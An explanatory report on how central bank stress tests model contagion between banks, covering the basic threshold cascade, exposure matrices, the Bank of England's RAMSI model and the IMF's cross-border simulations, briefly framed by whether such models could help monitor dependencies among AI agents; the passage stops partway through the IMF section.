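# Network contagion modules in central bank stress tests, and whether they offer a model for monitoring AI agents

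## How a stress test works and what a contagion module adds

A stress test calculates what a bank or a banking system would lose in a severe hypothetical scenario, such as a deep recession. Central banks and regulators run these tests to judge whether banks could absorb the losses and keep lending. The simplest tests treat each bank on its own and count only the losses that the scenario directly causes on its loans and securities. But banks also lend to one another, so a bank that cannot pay its debts causes losses at the banks that lent to it. A contagion module is the part of a stress test that computes how losses at some institutions cause losses at others.

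Researchers at central banks have built contagion models since the late 1990s, and the models became more central to supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions over many steps and often use tools or deal with other agents, can also depend on one another, so anyone who monitors them might want to know how far one agent's failure could spread. Whether the banking models would help depends on how they work in detail.

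### Capital and the CET1 ratio

One side of a bank's balance sheet lists its assets: mortgages, business loans, loans to other banks, government bonds and cash. The other side lists the funding that paid for them. Most of this funding is debt, mainly customers' deposits and money borrowed from investors and other banks. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and from profits the bank has kept. The two sides must be equal, so capital equals the value of the assets minus the debts. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against the common phrase that banks "hold" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. Capital is funding that the bank does not have to repay, which is why it can absorb losses.

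A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has capital of 5. If it loses 3 on bad loans, its assets fall to 97, its debts stay at 95 and its capital shrinks to 2. If it loses 6, its assets fall to 94, which is less than its debts, so it is insolvent and its creditors can no longer all get their money back.

Some assets are riskier than others, so regulators multiply each by a risk weight and compare capital with the weighted total. The CET1 (Common Equity Tier 1) ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. If all the capital in the example is CET1 and the average risk weight is 33%, the ratio is 5 divided by 33, or about 15%. A recession lowers the ratio by causing losses, which reduce the 5, and by raising the risk weights, because loans become riskier even while borrowers keep up their payments. If the average weight rises to 37%, the ratio falls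 to 13.5% with no losses at all. Both weights come from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), which gives them as the averages for large UK banks' credit exposures at the start of its latest test and one year into the scenario.

### From a scenario to first-round losses

*Stress testing of banks* (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016) divides a stress test into four stages. First, the authority writes a scenario and fixes the date of the balance sheets it will apply to. Second, models translate the scenario into losses and income at each bank. Third, these results are turned into projections of each bank's profits and capital over several years. Fourth, the authority decides what to do, which may mean asking one bank to strengthen its capital or changing the requirements for all of them. Many authorities also set a hurdle rate, a level of capital that a bank should stay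 above throughout the scenario.

In a bottom-up stress test, each bank calculates its losses with its own model, while in a top-down test the authority calculates every bank's losses with a single model. Banks know their own loans best, but they cannot see each other's books. This is a serious handicap when modelling contagion, which requires data from every bank.

The Bank of England's 2025 test combined the banks' estimates with its own. UK output fell by 5% in the scenario, unemployment rose to 8.5%, and house prices and share prices dropped sharply. The combined CET1 ratio of the seven participating lenders went from 14.5% to a low point of 11.0% in the first year, in these steps:

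| Item | Effect on the CET1 ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Income less operating expenses | +3.3 |
| Impairments (expected losses on loans) | −3.3 |
| Losses on traded assets | −2.0 |
| Misconduct costs and operational risk | −0.4 |
| Higher risk-weighted assets | −1.1 |
| Tax, payouts and other items | −0.8 |
| Extraordinary measures by the banks | +0.8 |
| **Total** | **−3.5** |

The low point was well above the regulatory minimum of 6.2%, and the Bank of England required no bank to raise capital. Impairments and trading losses of this kind are first-round losses, meaning that the scenario itself causes them at each bank. The published breakdown has no separate line for losses that one of the seven banks might cause another.

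### Why the 2008 crisis made authorities look further

Dent and colleagues describe regulators' stress tests before 2008 as mostly simple exercises with little direct effect on policy, and the scenarios that banks set themselves were far milder than the crisis. Harsher scenarios could have fixed some of these problems, but they could not have captured what followed the failure of Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, in September 2008. Lehman's creditors lost money directly, but Alessandri, Gai and colleagues (2009) argue in *Towards a Framework for Quantifying Systemic Stability* that contagion did more damage and arguably tipped a precarious banking system into a full crisis.

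*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's head of financial stability, explained why no bank could have worked this out alone. To judge the risk of lending to a bank, "you need to know your counterparty's counterparty too", and their counterparties in turn. Fully understanding Lehman's failure would have required a map of the entire financial network. Haldane thought such a map unrealistic even for the authorities, but concluded that they should try to supply the missing information because individual firms would not. As a rough indication of the stakes, the speech reported that a standard measure of the risk facing a typical large UK bank rose by about 40% when the calculation assumed that other institutions were under stress at the same time.

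One of Haldane's five proposals was therefore to treat the results of a common stress test as the start of the exercise. The authorities would feed the results back in to find second-round losses, which arise from the links between institutions or from their reactions to one another. Haldane was thinking of reactions such as selling assets and hoarding cash at least as much as unpaid loans, but the basic contagion module deals only with unpaid loans.

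An older, more practical motive came from the choice a supervisor faces when a bank is failing. It can bail the bank out, which encourages other banks to take risks, or let it fail, which might bring down others. *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2007), a survey of the early models, cites a 1995 study of 104 bank failures in which almost three quarters had involved some form of bailout. The fear of contagion behind those bailouts seemed reasonable. In mid-2005, loans to other banks made up 29% of the total assets of Swiss banks and 25% of those of German banks, and such loans exceeded the banks' capital in most of the countries Upper compared.

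### The steps of a basic module

The standard procedure, which Upper traces to work Craig Furfine published in 2003, proceeds in rounds. In a stress test, it works as follows.

1. Build the exposure matrix. An exposure is the amount one institution stands to lose if another does not pay. The matrix is a table with a row for each lender and a column for each borrower, so the cell *x<sub>ij</sub>* contains bank *i*'s exposure to bank *j*.
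2. Apply the first-round losses, by subtracting from each bank's capital what the scenario costs it.
3. Find the failures, meaning every bank whose losses exceed its capital.
4. Pass losses to creditors. Each bank that lent to a failed bank loses its exposure multiplied by the loss given default, the share of an exposure that is lost when the borrower fails.
5. Return to step 3 with the new losses, and stop when a round produces no further failure.

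In symbols, bank *i* with capital *c<sub>i</sub>* and first-round loss *s<sub>i</sub>* fails when

*s<sub>i</sub>* + LGD × (the sum of *x<sub>ij</sub>* over all failed banks *j*) > *c<sub>i</sub>*

where LGD is the loss given default. Every round that continues the process adds at least one failed bank, so it has to end.

Most of the early studies left out step 2. They assumed that one bank had failed, traced the consequences, and repeated this for each bank. This suits a failure caused by fraud, when the other banks are healthy, but not one in a recession, when the others are under strain too. When Elsinger, Lehar and Summer simulated common economic shocks to Austrian banks, failures by contagion were still rare compared with failures caused by ordinary bad loans, but they were much more likely when the shock had already weakened the creditors. Stress tests are concerned with banks in this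 weakened state, which is the reason to run the contagion module after the first-round losses and not as a separate exercise.

### An example with three banks

Banks A, B and C have capital of 5, 6 and 4. B has lent 8 to A. C has lent 1 to A and 5 to B. The exposure matrix, with capital added in a last column, is:

| Lender | Exposure to A | Exposure to B | Exposure to C | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
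| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The scenario costs A 6 and the others nothing. A's loss exceeds its capital of 5, so A fails.

Suppose first that the loss given default is 100%. B loses the whole 8 it lent to A, which is more than its capital of 6, and fails. C loses 1 of its capital of 4 and survives the round. In the next round B's failure costs C another 5, which is more than the 3 it has left, and C fails too. C could have absorbed the loss on its own loan to A, but it failed because B's loan to A had made B fail. A first-round loss of 6 has led to second-round losses of 14, and all three banks have failed.

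At a loss given default of 40%, B loses 3.2 and C loses 0.4. Both survive, so the process stops after one round, with second-round losses of 3.6. B fails if 8 times the loss given default exceeds 6, which happens above 75%, and C then fails too. The number of failed banks therefore jumps from one at 75% to three at 76%.

The results therefore depend heavily on the loss given default, which nobody knows well. Suppose that A is the bank described earlier, with assets of 100 and debts of 95. After its loss it has 94 to pay 95, and if it could sell everything at book value and share the proceeds equally, its creditors would lose about 1%. Higher figures make sense only because bankruptcy is expensive, assets sell for less than their book value and repayment takes years. The creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that failed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their claims by 1999, so their loss given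 default was still 28% after 25 years and presumably far higher in the first week. The Austrian study calculated the figure from balance sheets instead of assuming it, and got a median of 35%, with a tenth of cases at 7% or below and a tenth at 100%. Most researchers use a single value for all banks, then rerun the model with other values. Upper reports Belgian evidence that ignoring the variation between banks understates contagion, though it is unclear how far that result generalises.

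If the loss given default is again 100% but A has capital of 7 instead of 5, A loses 6, keeps 1 and survives. No bank fails at step 3, so there are no losses to pass on at step 4. The two extra units of capital at A reduce the second-round loss from 14 to zero. This is threshold contagion, in which losses spread through the model only when an institution crosses a set failure point.

A loss of zero is hard to believe for B, which has lent 8 to a bank with 1 of capital left. Any buyer of that loan would want a discount. Moving the failure point does not solve this problem. In the prototype of the Bank of England's RAMSI model, Alessandri and colleagues set it at a regulatory minimum above zero. Banks therefore fail sooner, but a bank just above the minimum still causes its creditors no loss. In later models of distress contagion, creditors can mark down their claims on a weakened bank before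 it fails.

With real data, the threshold models gave much the same result as the example: contagion was usually absent but occasionally severe. In Upper's survey, the worst single failure brought down other banks with 16% of the system's assets in Italy and in the UK, and 20% in Belgium. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little scope for contagion. The most alarming figure, 76% for Germany, fell to 15% once the model included the guarantees that German banks had from the state and from each other. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) also concluded, after the crisis, that contagious defaults are unlikely but could destroy a substantial part of a banking system if they happen.

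Some of that reassurance arises because the basic module leaves out three things that can make a crisis worse. Creditors who doubt a bank may withdraw their funding, and the bank may then run out of cash even though its assets still exceed its debts. A bank that needs cash quickly may resort to a fire sale, a forced sale of assets that lowers their price and so causes losses for others who hold them. And one bank's failure may destroy confidence in similar-looking banks, even if they never lent to it. All three depend on people's decisions, but the banks in the module only absorb losses. Upper thought this lack of behaviour was the main reason such models were better at identifying critical banks than at stress testing.

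### Where the exposures come from

Researchers have to assemble the matrix for a real banking system from data. The best source is a credit register, a database in which banks must report their loans to the authorities. When Upper wrote, the reports in Italy, Hungary and Mexico covered every loan between banks, so researchers could fill in the whole matrix. Elsewhere banks reported only large exposures. In Belgium the cut-off was 10% of a bank's own funds, which left out many smaller loans that could matter in combination.

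Payment records can also reveal loans between banks. An overnight loan shows up as a round sum that one bank sends to another and gets back the next day with a little interest, so a computer can search for such pairs of payments. In Denmark, this method reproduced the exposures that banks reported on a number of control days. In Germany, where some payments went through private systems, it found only about 600 transactions a day among more than 2,000 banks. It also misses any loan that the borrower has not yet repaid.

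Balance sheets are available almost everywhere, but they show only how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from all other banks combined. For 100 banks, a modeller has to infer 9,900 possible exposures from 200 totals, and a vast number of different matrices of exposures fit those totals. Modellers usually choose one by maximum entropy, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow.

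Spreading loans evenly across borrowers distorts the result. Suppose banks D and E have each lent 10, and banks F and G have each borrowed 10. D lent everything to F and E lent everything to G, but maximum entropy assigns 5 to each lender-borrower pair. If F fails with a loss given default of 100%, and D and E each have capital of 6, the estimated matrix shows both losing 5 and surviving, when in fact D loses 10 and fails. If they each have capital of 4, the estimate shows both failing, when in fact E loses nothing. The method understates contagion when shocks are small relative to capital and overstates it when they are large. Mistrulli found this pattern in Italian data, where the true matrix was available for comparison. Maximum entropy gave too little contagion at low values of loss given default and too much at high ones.

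## The Bank of England's RAMSI model, 2009 to 2012

In 2002, the Austrian central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank (OeNB), began building a model with Austria's financial regulator and academic researchers. Unlike most of the early contagion studies, the model calculated first-round losses as well as contagion. *Systemic Risk Monitor* (Boss, Krenn and colleagues, 2006) describes it.

The Monitor used banks' supervisory reports and a register of major loans, both of which the OeNB already collected. According to the OeNB's *Stress tests*, an overview of its methods, analysts could simulate losses from bad loans and from falling securities prices at the same time, then work out how far the damage would spread between banks. *The banking system as network* (Puhr and Siebenbrunner, 2015) reproduced one such exercise, in which analysts raised the share of foreign-currency loans in default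 step by step, up to 100%, and counted the banks that failed from their own losses separately from those that failed by contagion.

In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) applied the underlying method to data on every Austrian bank. Most of the systemic risk they measured arose because banks held similar assets, so one downturn hurt many of them at once. Contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of the banking system, and its reach depended heavily on how much value a bankruptcy destroyed.

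The Bank of England's Risk Assessment Model for Systemic Institutions, or RAMSI, grew out of this work. Claus Puhr of the OeNB co-wrote both the Austrian paper and, with Alessandri and others, the 2009 account of the RAMSI prototype. The Austrian model projected only one quarter ahead, which is too short for a recession to show up fully in loan losses. The British prototype projected three years ahead, carried each bank's profits and losses forward from quarter to quarter, and added interest income and fire sales.

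Aikman, Alessandri and colleagues (2009) then rebuilt the prototype in *Funding liquidity risk in a quantitative model of systemic stability*. The prototype had sorted each bank's balance sheet into 15 classes of assets and eight of liabilities. The new version had about 650 balance sheet entries for each of the ten largest UK banks, mostly taken from published accounts. Its main innovation was to model the risk that a bank's lenders would refuse to keep lending.

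### From the economy to a bank's capital

In the 2009 model, each quarter starts with a statistical forecast of 24 economic variables, including UK output, unemployment, house prices and interest rates, based on their values in the previous two quarters. The model then adds a random shock to the forecast. This shock is the only source of randomness in RAMSI, so a given path for the economy always produces the same outcome at every bank, and a user can trace any failure back to its economic cause.

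In RAMSI, the economy determines how many borrowers default. A bank's loss on each type of loan is the probability of default times the loss given default times the amount lent. The default rate on mortgages depends on unemployment, interest payments relative to household income, and how much equity owners have in their homes. The model then adjusts each bank's losses for its past record, so a historically cautious lender continues to lose less than its rivals.

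These equations probably understated the losses in a bad recession. The mortgage equation accounted for only about half of the rise in arrears in the early 1990s. The model also treated every loan book as a vast number of tiny loans, so it left out the damage one large corporate default can do.

Interest income depends on how quickly a bank can change what it charges. Banks in the model price a new loan so that expected interest covers expected losses. For a loan whose rate resets after one period, the fair rate is

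*R* = (*r* + PD × LGD) / (1 − PD × LGD)

where *r* is the risk-free interest rate, PD the probability of default and LGD the loss given default. If *r* is 4%, PD is 2% and LGD is 50%, the fair rate is 5.05%. If PD then doubles, the fair rate rises to 6.12%, but the bank goes on receiving 5.05% until the reset date. A sudden downturn therefore squeezes a bank most when its loans reset slowly.

Fees, commissions and other income unrelated to interest or trading made up almost half of UK banks' operating income in 2007. UK data on this income were too sparse to support an equation, so the team estimated one from the combined accounts of more than 7,000 US banks. As a placeholder, the model set trading income at a constant share of each bank's portfolio, using the 2007 rate. Aikman and colleagues conceded that no model of systemic risk could credibly ignore gains and losses on traded assets,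 and they planned to include them in the next version.

After operating costs, tax and dividends, any remaining profit adds to the bank's Tier 1 capital and any loss reduces it. Tier 1 capital is a regulatory measure slightly broader than CET1.

### The danger zone

A weakened bank then has to pay more to borrow. RAMSI predicts each bank's credit rating from the state of the economy and the bank's profits, costs, loan losses and market share. It uses an equation fitted to Moody's ratings of 293 banks in 33 countries. Each rating corresponds to an interest rate premium observed in the bond market. A downgrade raises the bank's borrowing costs, which reduces its profits and may lead to another downgrade.

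This squeeze is gradual, but in a crisis lenders may withdraw altogether. Developed countries had seen few such episodes, so the team could not estimate from data when one would happen. They built a scoring system instead, in which a bank collects points on eight indicators:

- **Solvency:** the bank's expected future Tier 1 ratio.
- **Liquidity:** the mismatch between its short-term market borrowing and its short-term assets, and its overall reliance on market funding.
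- **Confidence:** unexpected recent losses, similarity to a bank already in trouble, the premium that banks charge one another for loans, a fall in share prices, and weak recent GDP.

The three areas carry roughly equal weight. A bank can reach the danger zone through an extreme score in one of them or moderate scores in several. In the full design, investors stop making long-term unsecured loans to a bank at 25 points and short-term ones at 35. Aikman and colleagues ran a simpler version that ignored the 25-point threshold, used the current Tier 1 ratio instead of the expected one, and left out unexpected losses. In this version, a bank failed when it reached 35 points.

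The team chose the weights by judgement after studying past crises, including that of Continental Illinois, a US bank. Its score passed 25 points in July 1982, when it lost its longer-term domestic funding, and 35 in May 1984, when it suffered a global run. This match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because case studies like this one also guided the choice of weights. The team described the method as simple and transparent but subjective.

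### How one failure spreads

When a bank fails in the model, it immediately loses 10% of its remaining assets. The figure comes from James's 1991 study of bank failures and represents legal fees, redundancy payments and the loss of established relationships with borrowers. The 10% loss matters a great deal because a bank can reach 35 points while its assets still exceed its debts. For example, a failed bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 could otherwise repay everyone, but the loss cuts its assets to 90 and leaves creditors 5 short.

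In the prototype, depositors and other non-bank creditors had first claim on the failed bank's remaining assets. If 10 of the 95 is money borrowed from other banks, those banks bear the whole shortfall of 5 and lose half of what they lent. RAMSI therefore calculates the loss given default from the failed bank's balance sheet, whereas the basic module assumes it.

The model needs an exposure matrix to determine which banks bear the loss. The matrix covers the major UK banks, some smaller ones and a selection of large international financial institutions. The team entered the large exposures that banks had reported and filled the gaps by maximum entropy, capping each estimate at the reporting threshold because banks had to report anything larger. They assigned any lending still unaccounted for to an imaginary group of borrowers that could never fail. The matrix stayed the same for all three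 years, although real banks change whom they lend to, especially in a crisis.

RAMSI then settles the debts between banks with a method that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. Each bank pays either what it owes or, if it has less, everything it has:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>* + the sum of *w<sub>ji</sub>* × *p<sub>j</sub>* over all other banks *j*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is what bank *i* pays to other banks, *d<sub>i</sub>* is what it owes them, *a<sub>i</sub>* is what it has left from other sources after paying its non-bank creditors, and *w<sub>ji</sub>* is bank *i*'s share of the payments bank *j* makes.

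Suppose the failed bank pays only 5 of the 10 it owes, and bank H had lent it 6. H receives 3. If H has 3 from other sources and owes 7 to other banks, it can pay only 6, and less if it has bankruptcy costs of its own. Each bank's payments can depend on every other bank's, so the computer solves for all of them together.

The failed bank also puts securities up for sale, which lowers their price. For each type of security, the new price is

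*P′* = max{0, *P* × (2 − e<sup>θ*S*/(*M*+ε)</sup>)}

where *P* is the old price, *S* the value sold and *M* the normal depth of the market. The term ε lets that depth vary with economic conditions, and θ measures how hard it is to find buyers. If the bank sells nothing, the exponential equals 1 and the price does not change.

The team based θ on an episode in 2005, when hedge funds sold about 5% of all US convertible bonds and the price fell by at most 2.7%. They then set *M* for each market by deciding how far the price should fall if the UK bank with the largest holdings sold all of them. They chose 2% for shares, 4% for corporate debt, and 5% for securities backed by mortgages and other assets. Under the formula, if one sale lowers the price by 5%, a sale twice as large lowers it by about 10.3%, so the price drop grows slightly faster than the sale. In the prototype's formula, each further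 sale lowered the price by slightly less than the one before.

Other banks have to value their own holdings at the lower price for that quarter, after which the price recovers fully and the loss disappears. Alessandri and colleagues had already noted that the financial crisis suggested prices recover more slowly, which would make fire sales more damaging.

The last effect can spread between banks that have no loans to each other and no shared assets. Banks that resemble the failed one receive danger zone points, because their lenders may fear that they will fail too. *RAMSI* (Burrows, Learmonth and McKeown, 2012) describes the later version of the model, in which two banks count as similar if their share prices have tended to move together.

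The model then recalculates every surviving bank's score. If another bank has reached 35 points, it fails and the process repeats. Once the failures stop, the survivors prepare for the next quarter. A profitable bank expands until its capital ratio returns to its target, buying assets in the same proportions as on its initial balance sheet. A bank whose costs exceed its income cannot sell assets or raise capital, so it borrows more. Real banks would try to protect themselves, and might hurt other banks by cutting loans or selling assets. RAMSI leaves out these defences, as well as any rescue by a government or central bank.

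### The 2009 simulations

Aikman and colleagues started from the ten banks' balance sheets at the end of 2007 and ran 500 three-year simulations, each with different economic shocks. They stressed that the results illustrated how the model behaved and were not a forecast for the banks.

The banking system stayed healthy in most draws, but the distribution of results had a second, much smaller peak among the worst outcomes. Very bad outcomes were more likely than moderately bad ones, even though the economic shocks followed a bell curve. This happened because banks in the model fail abruptly. A bank causes no second-round losses until its score reaches 35 points, when it loses a tenth of its assets and may bring down others.

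The earlier prototype gives a clearer idea of how much each channel contributed. Interbank losses and fire sales together did far more damage than either one alone. Alessandri and colleagues ran the prototype 1,000 times, and in 18 of those draws at least one bank failed from its own losses. With both channels switched on, at least three banks failed in every one of the 18. With only one channel on, a pair of contagious failures occurred less than half the time. The figure of 18 doesn't measure how likely a crisis was, because the researchers deliberately made trading losses large enough to cause some failures. With no trading gains or losses, the system was profitable in every draw.

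To show how a crisis unfolds bank by bank, Aikman and colleagues took apart one extreme draw, in which three banks failed. The scores were as follows, leaving out three indicators that stayed at zero:

| Indicator | Bank 1 | Bank 2 at first | Bank 2 after one failure | Bank 3 at first | Bank 3 after one failure | Bank 3 after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 ratio | 20.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
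| Short-term funding mismatch | 2 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reliance on market funding | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Similarity to a troubled bank | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Premium on interbank loans | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **41.5** | **26.5** | **35.5** | **26** | **33** | **38** |

Bank 1 failed mainly because of its falling capital, though its weak funding contributed. The team noted that, across the simulations, failing banks still had more capital than the regulatory minimum of 4%. The prototype, which looked only at capital, would have let them survive. Without the 10 points for the interbank premium, Bank 1 would have scored only 31.5 and would not have failed. The statistical model forecast that premium badly, so the team had fixed its path in advance from market prices instead of drawing it at random.

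Bank 2 failed, despite having no capital problem, because its resemblance to Bank 1 added 9 points to its score and took it half a point over the limit. If the team's scale had given 8 points for the resemblance, Bank 2 would have survived and Bank 3 would have stayed at 33 points.

Bank 3's growing resemblance to failed banks added 3 points to its score, enough to take it from 33 to 36 even if it had lost nothing. Its losses on loans to Bank 2 and on securities whose price the fire sales had depressed added only 2 points. Aikman and colleagues attributed the bank's failure to those losses, which seems inconsistent with their own scores. Similarity points, which rest on judgement, were enough to cause both contagious failures in this draw. The exposure matrix and the fire-sale formula took far more work to build but made no difference to which banks failed.

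### The IMF's 2011 assessment of the UK

RAMSI's first detailed public application came in 2011, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the UK under its Financial Sector Assessment Program, a series of reviews of national financial systems. The IMF used its own model, the banks ran bottom-up tests, and Bank of England staff ran RAMSI. Burrows and colleagues describe the RAMSI exercise in detail.

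The exercise covered the five banks that did the most business in the UK: HSBC, Barclays, Santander, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland. Staff projected the banks' balance sheets from the end of 2010 to 2015 under a baseline forecast and three adverse scenarios. In the "severe double-dip" scenario, UK output fell by 0.2% in 2011 and 2.6% in 2012 and then barely grew, compared with baseline growth of about 2% a year. Property and share prices also dropped sharply in this scenario, and unemployment stayed high.

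Over the five years, the banks' combined profits were about £115 billion lower than in the baseline. These were the main causes:

| Source of lower profits | Effect relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Credit losses | About £50 billion over five years |
| Trading income | £45 billion over the first three years |
| Net interest income | Over £20 billion in the first two years |
| Write-downs of government and bank debt | Over £20 billion |

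The shortfall amounted to 60% of baseline profits, so the five banks together still earned about £75 billion. They made a small combined loss in the first year and were profitable after that. No bank's capital fell far enough to trigger the model's contagion effects.

Burrows and colleagues attribute this to RAMSI's thresholds for capital ratios and danger zone scores. The feedback effects often never begin unless the scenario is severe enough and a bank starts out weak. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from a result of zero whether the banks were comfortably safe or whether one was a single point from failure. Burrows and colleagues hoped to trigger the effects in stages in future versions. Aikman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2009 with the 25-point threshold, which would have made a bank more dependent on short-term funding before it failed.

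The design of the exercise also made contagion less likely to appear. The 2009 simulations ran the economy through 500 paths, so they could find rare disasters. In 2011 the staff ran four chosen paths, and would have seen contagion only if one of them had happened to be bad enough. They also assumed that a bank not on course for its capital target would protect its capital by paying no dividends and putting its earnings into safe assets. They acknowledged that shareholders might have pushed for dividends anyway.

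Much of the loss that RAMSI did report came from outside its equations. The staff replaced the model's results with judgement in three areas:

- **Funding costs:** Tests had shown that RAMSI could not produce increases as damaging as those of the financial crisis. The staff raised each bank's borrowing costs by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, based on what had happened between 2008 and 2010, with the largest increases for the weakest banks.
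- **Trading losses:** RAMSI now had an equation for trading income, but it did badly when the team tested it on the crisis, largely because it missed the losses on complex securities. The staff followed the IMF's guidance and tied trading income to GDP growth, using the recent recession as a guide.
- **Foreign credit losses:** The equations worked reasonably well for UK loans, but the data on foreign loans were too poor. In applications of the model, the staff tended to use separate forecasts and judgement for these, especially in the euro area, where losses differed greatly from bank to bank.

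The IMF itself set the size of the write-downs on government and bank debt. Extra credit losses account for only £50 billion of the £115 billion shortfall, so more than half came from trading income, funding costs and write-downs, which depended largely on assumptions. Having to set funding costs by hand is particularly awkward because the link between a bank's health and its funding was the main innovation of the 2009 version.

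Burrows and colleagues admitted most of these weaknesses and called RAMSI "in no sense perfect", but argued that its simplicity made it easy to interpret. RAMSI's banks follow fixed rules, so a user can trace a fall in capital to the unemployment or house prices that caused it. RAMSI also treats every bank alike, whereas two banks with identical balance sheets could report different losses if each used its own model. The Bank of England never meant to rely on RAMSI alone.

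This is a good defence of the first-round calculation but a weaker defence of the contagion modelling, where the outcome depends on thresholds and scores set by judgement, even if users can see clearly how they work.

The paper also compares RAMSI's results with those of the banks' own bottom-up tests. The adverse scenario reduced capital ratios by similar amounts in both, slightly more in RAMSI. The paper describes this similarity as somewhat reassuring but notes that it might be chance. The similarity is not evidence about contagion, because RAMSI's contagion effects never started and the banks' tests could not include any.

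Taken at face value, the results suggested that the UK banking system could withstand the severe scenario, and Burrows and colleagues mention no supervisory action that followed from them. The exercise did draw attention to the banks' reliance on market funding and their holdings of government debt as weaknesses. Investors began to worry about the banks' holdings of some European government debt in the second half of 2011, soon after the IMF published its assessment. Drawing attention to this debt was a success for the exercise as a whole more than for RAMSI, because the IMF had prescribed the write-downs.

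### What became of RAMSI

In 2010 the government announced plans for a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, which would look for risks to the financial system as a whole. According to the Bank's *RAMSI*, a summary article from September 2012, the committee would consider results from models of this kind among many other sources. Burrows and colleagues planned to improve how the model handled second-round effects and to add the damage that weakened banks do to the wider economy.

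The Bank does not appear to have published a later exercise with RAMSI or announced that it had retired the model. At a London conference in October 2015, Puhr and Siebenbrunner of the OeNB still named RAMSI as an example of a contagion model in supervisory use, but their source was the 2009 prototype paper. The Bank later used a separate solvency contagion model for its annual stress tests.

The Austrian model had a clearer successor. The OeNB replaced the Systemic Risk Monitor with ARNIE (Applied Risk Network and Impact Assessment Engine). According to the OeNB's *Stress testing*, it introduced ARNIE in 2013 and still uses it frequently. In 2024 the OeNB added balance sheets that change during the scenario to its stress-testing system. RAMSI had included these in a simple form from the start.

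By then, Puhr and Siebenbrunner had concluded that studying only a cascade of unpaid loans gives supervisors limited information and may understate contagion. In a preliminary comparison of unpaid loans, fire sales and falling market values, they reported that fire sales had by far the largest effect.

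## The IMF's network simulations in country assessments

The IMF's 2011 review of the UK, for which Bank of England staff ran RAMSI, was part of the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). In each assessment, an IMF team visits a country, tests its financial system and advises the authorities on what to change. The IMF's *Austria Financial System Stability Assessment* (2026) explains that the programme judges the stability of the system as a whole, not of individual institutions. The advice is not binding, and by 2026 Austria had not acted on several recommendations from its 2020 assessment.

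IMF teams move from country to country, so they need a contagion model that they can set up quickly and apply in much the same way everywhere. According to *Interconnectedness and Contagion Analysis* (Bricco and Xu 2019), a guide to the IMF's methods, teams with data on loans between institutions typically use a simulation by the IMF economists Marco Espinosa-Vega and Juan Solé, or a variant of it.

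### The failure condition

Like most of the early studies, *Cross-Border Financial Surveillance* (Espinosa-Vega and Solé, 2010) makes each institution in a network fail in turn, with no recession or other scenario to explain the first failure. It keeps the basic module's losses on loans and adds a second loss for banks that had borrowed from the failed bank. These banks lose that funding, and if they cannot replace all of it, they have to sell assets at a discount.

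Bank *i* fails when

*c<sub>i</sub>* < the sum of (λ × *x<sub>ij</sub>* + ρ × δ × *x<sub>ji</sub>*) over all failed banks *j*

The symbols mean:

- *c<sub>i</sub>* is bank *i*'s capital.
- *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount bank *i* has lent to failed bank *j*.
- λ is the loss given default.
- *x<sub>ji</sub>* is the amount bank *j* had lent to bank *i*.
- ρ is the share of that funding which bank *i* cannot replace.
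- δ is the loss bank *i* makes on each unit of cash it raises by selling assets.

In the baseline, λ is 100% because banks can recover nothing in the first days after a default. Banks replace 65% of their lost funding, so ρ is 0.35. Assets sell for half their book value, so a bank must sell assets with a book value of 2 to raise 1 in cash, and δ equals 1.

Suppose bank J fails. Bank K has capital of 10, has lent 4 to J and has borrowed 20 from J. K loses the 4 it lent. It must also repay the 20 it borrowed, but can borrow only 13 elsewhere. To raise the other 7, it sells assets with a book value of 14 and loses 7 on the sale. Its total loss is 11, more than its capital, so it fails. If K had not borrowed from J, it would have lost only 4 and survived.

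The funding part makes two simplifications that matter later. First, the discount is fixed in advance and hurts only the bank that sells, whereas a fire sale in RAMSI also lowers the value of other banks' holdings. Second, the model assumes that K must repay everything at once. Bricco and Xu point out that a borrower loses a failed lender's funding only if the loan falls due.

### Eighteen banking systems at the end of 2007

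Espinosa-Vega and Solé applied the method to 18 developed countries. They treated each country's banks as a single institution and assumed that it defaulted on all its debts to banks abroad. They admitted that this was extreme and presented the results as an illustration. Pooling the capital of a country's banks also hides weak ones, because the model offsets one bank's losses with the capital of all the others.

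The data on cross-border lending came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, which publishes them in two forms. Suppose Deutsche Bank's London subsidiary lends to the London subsidiary of Santander, a Spanish bank. On an "immediate borrower" basis, this is a German loan to the UK. On an "ultimate risk" basis, it is a German loan to Spain if Santander's head office guarantees the debt. Espinosa-Vega and Solé used the immediate borrower data for their main results and the ultimate risk data as a check.

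The table gives the number of other banking systems, out of 17, that each failure brought down.

| First to fail | Immediate borrower: loan losses only | Immediate borrower: loan and funding losses | Ultimate risk: loan losses only | Ultimate risk: loan and funding losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 17 | 10 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Italy | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
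| France | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Germany | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

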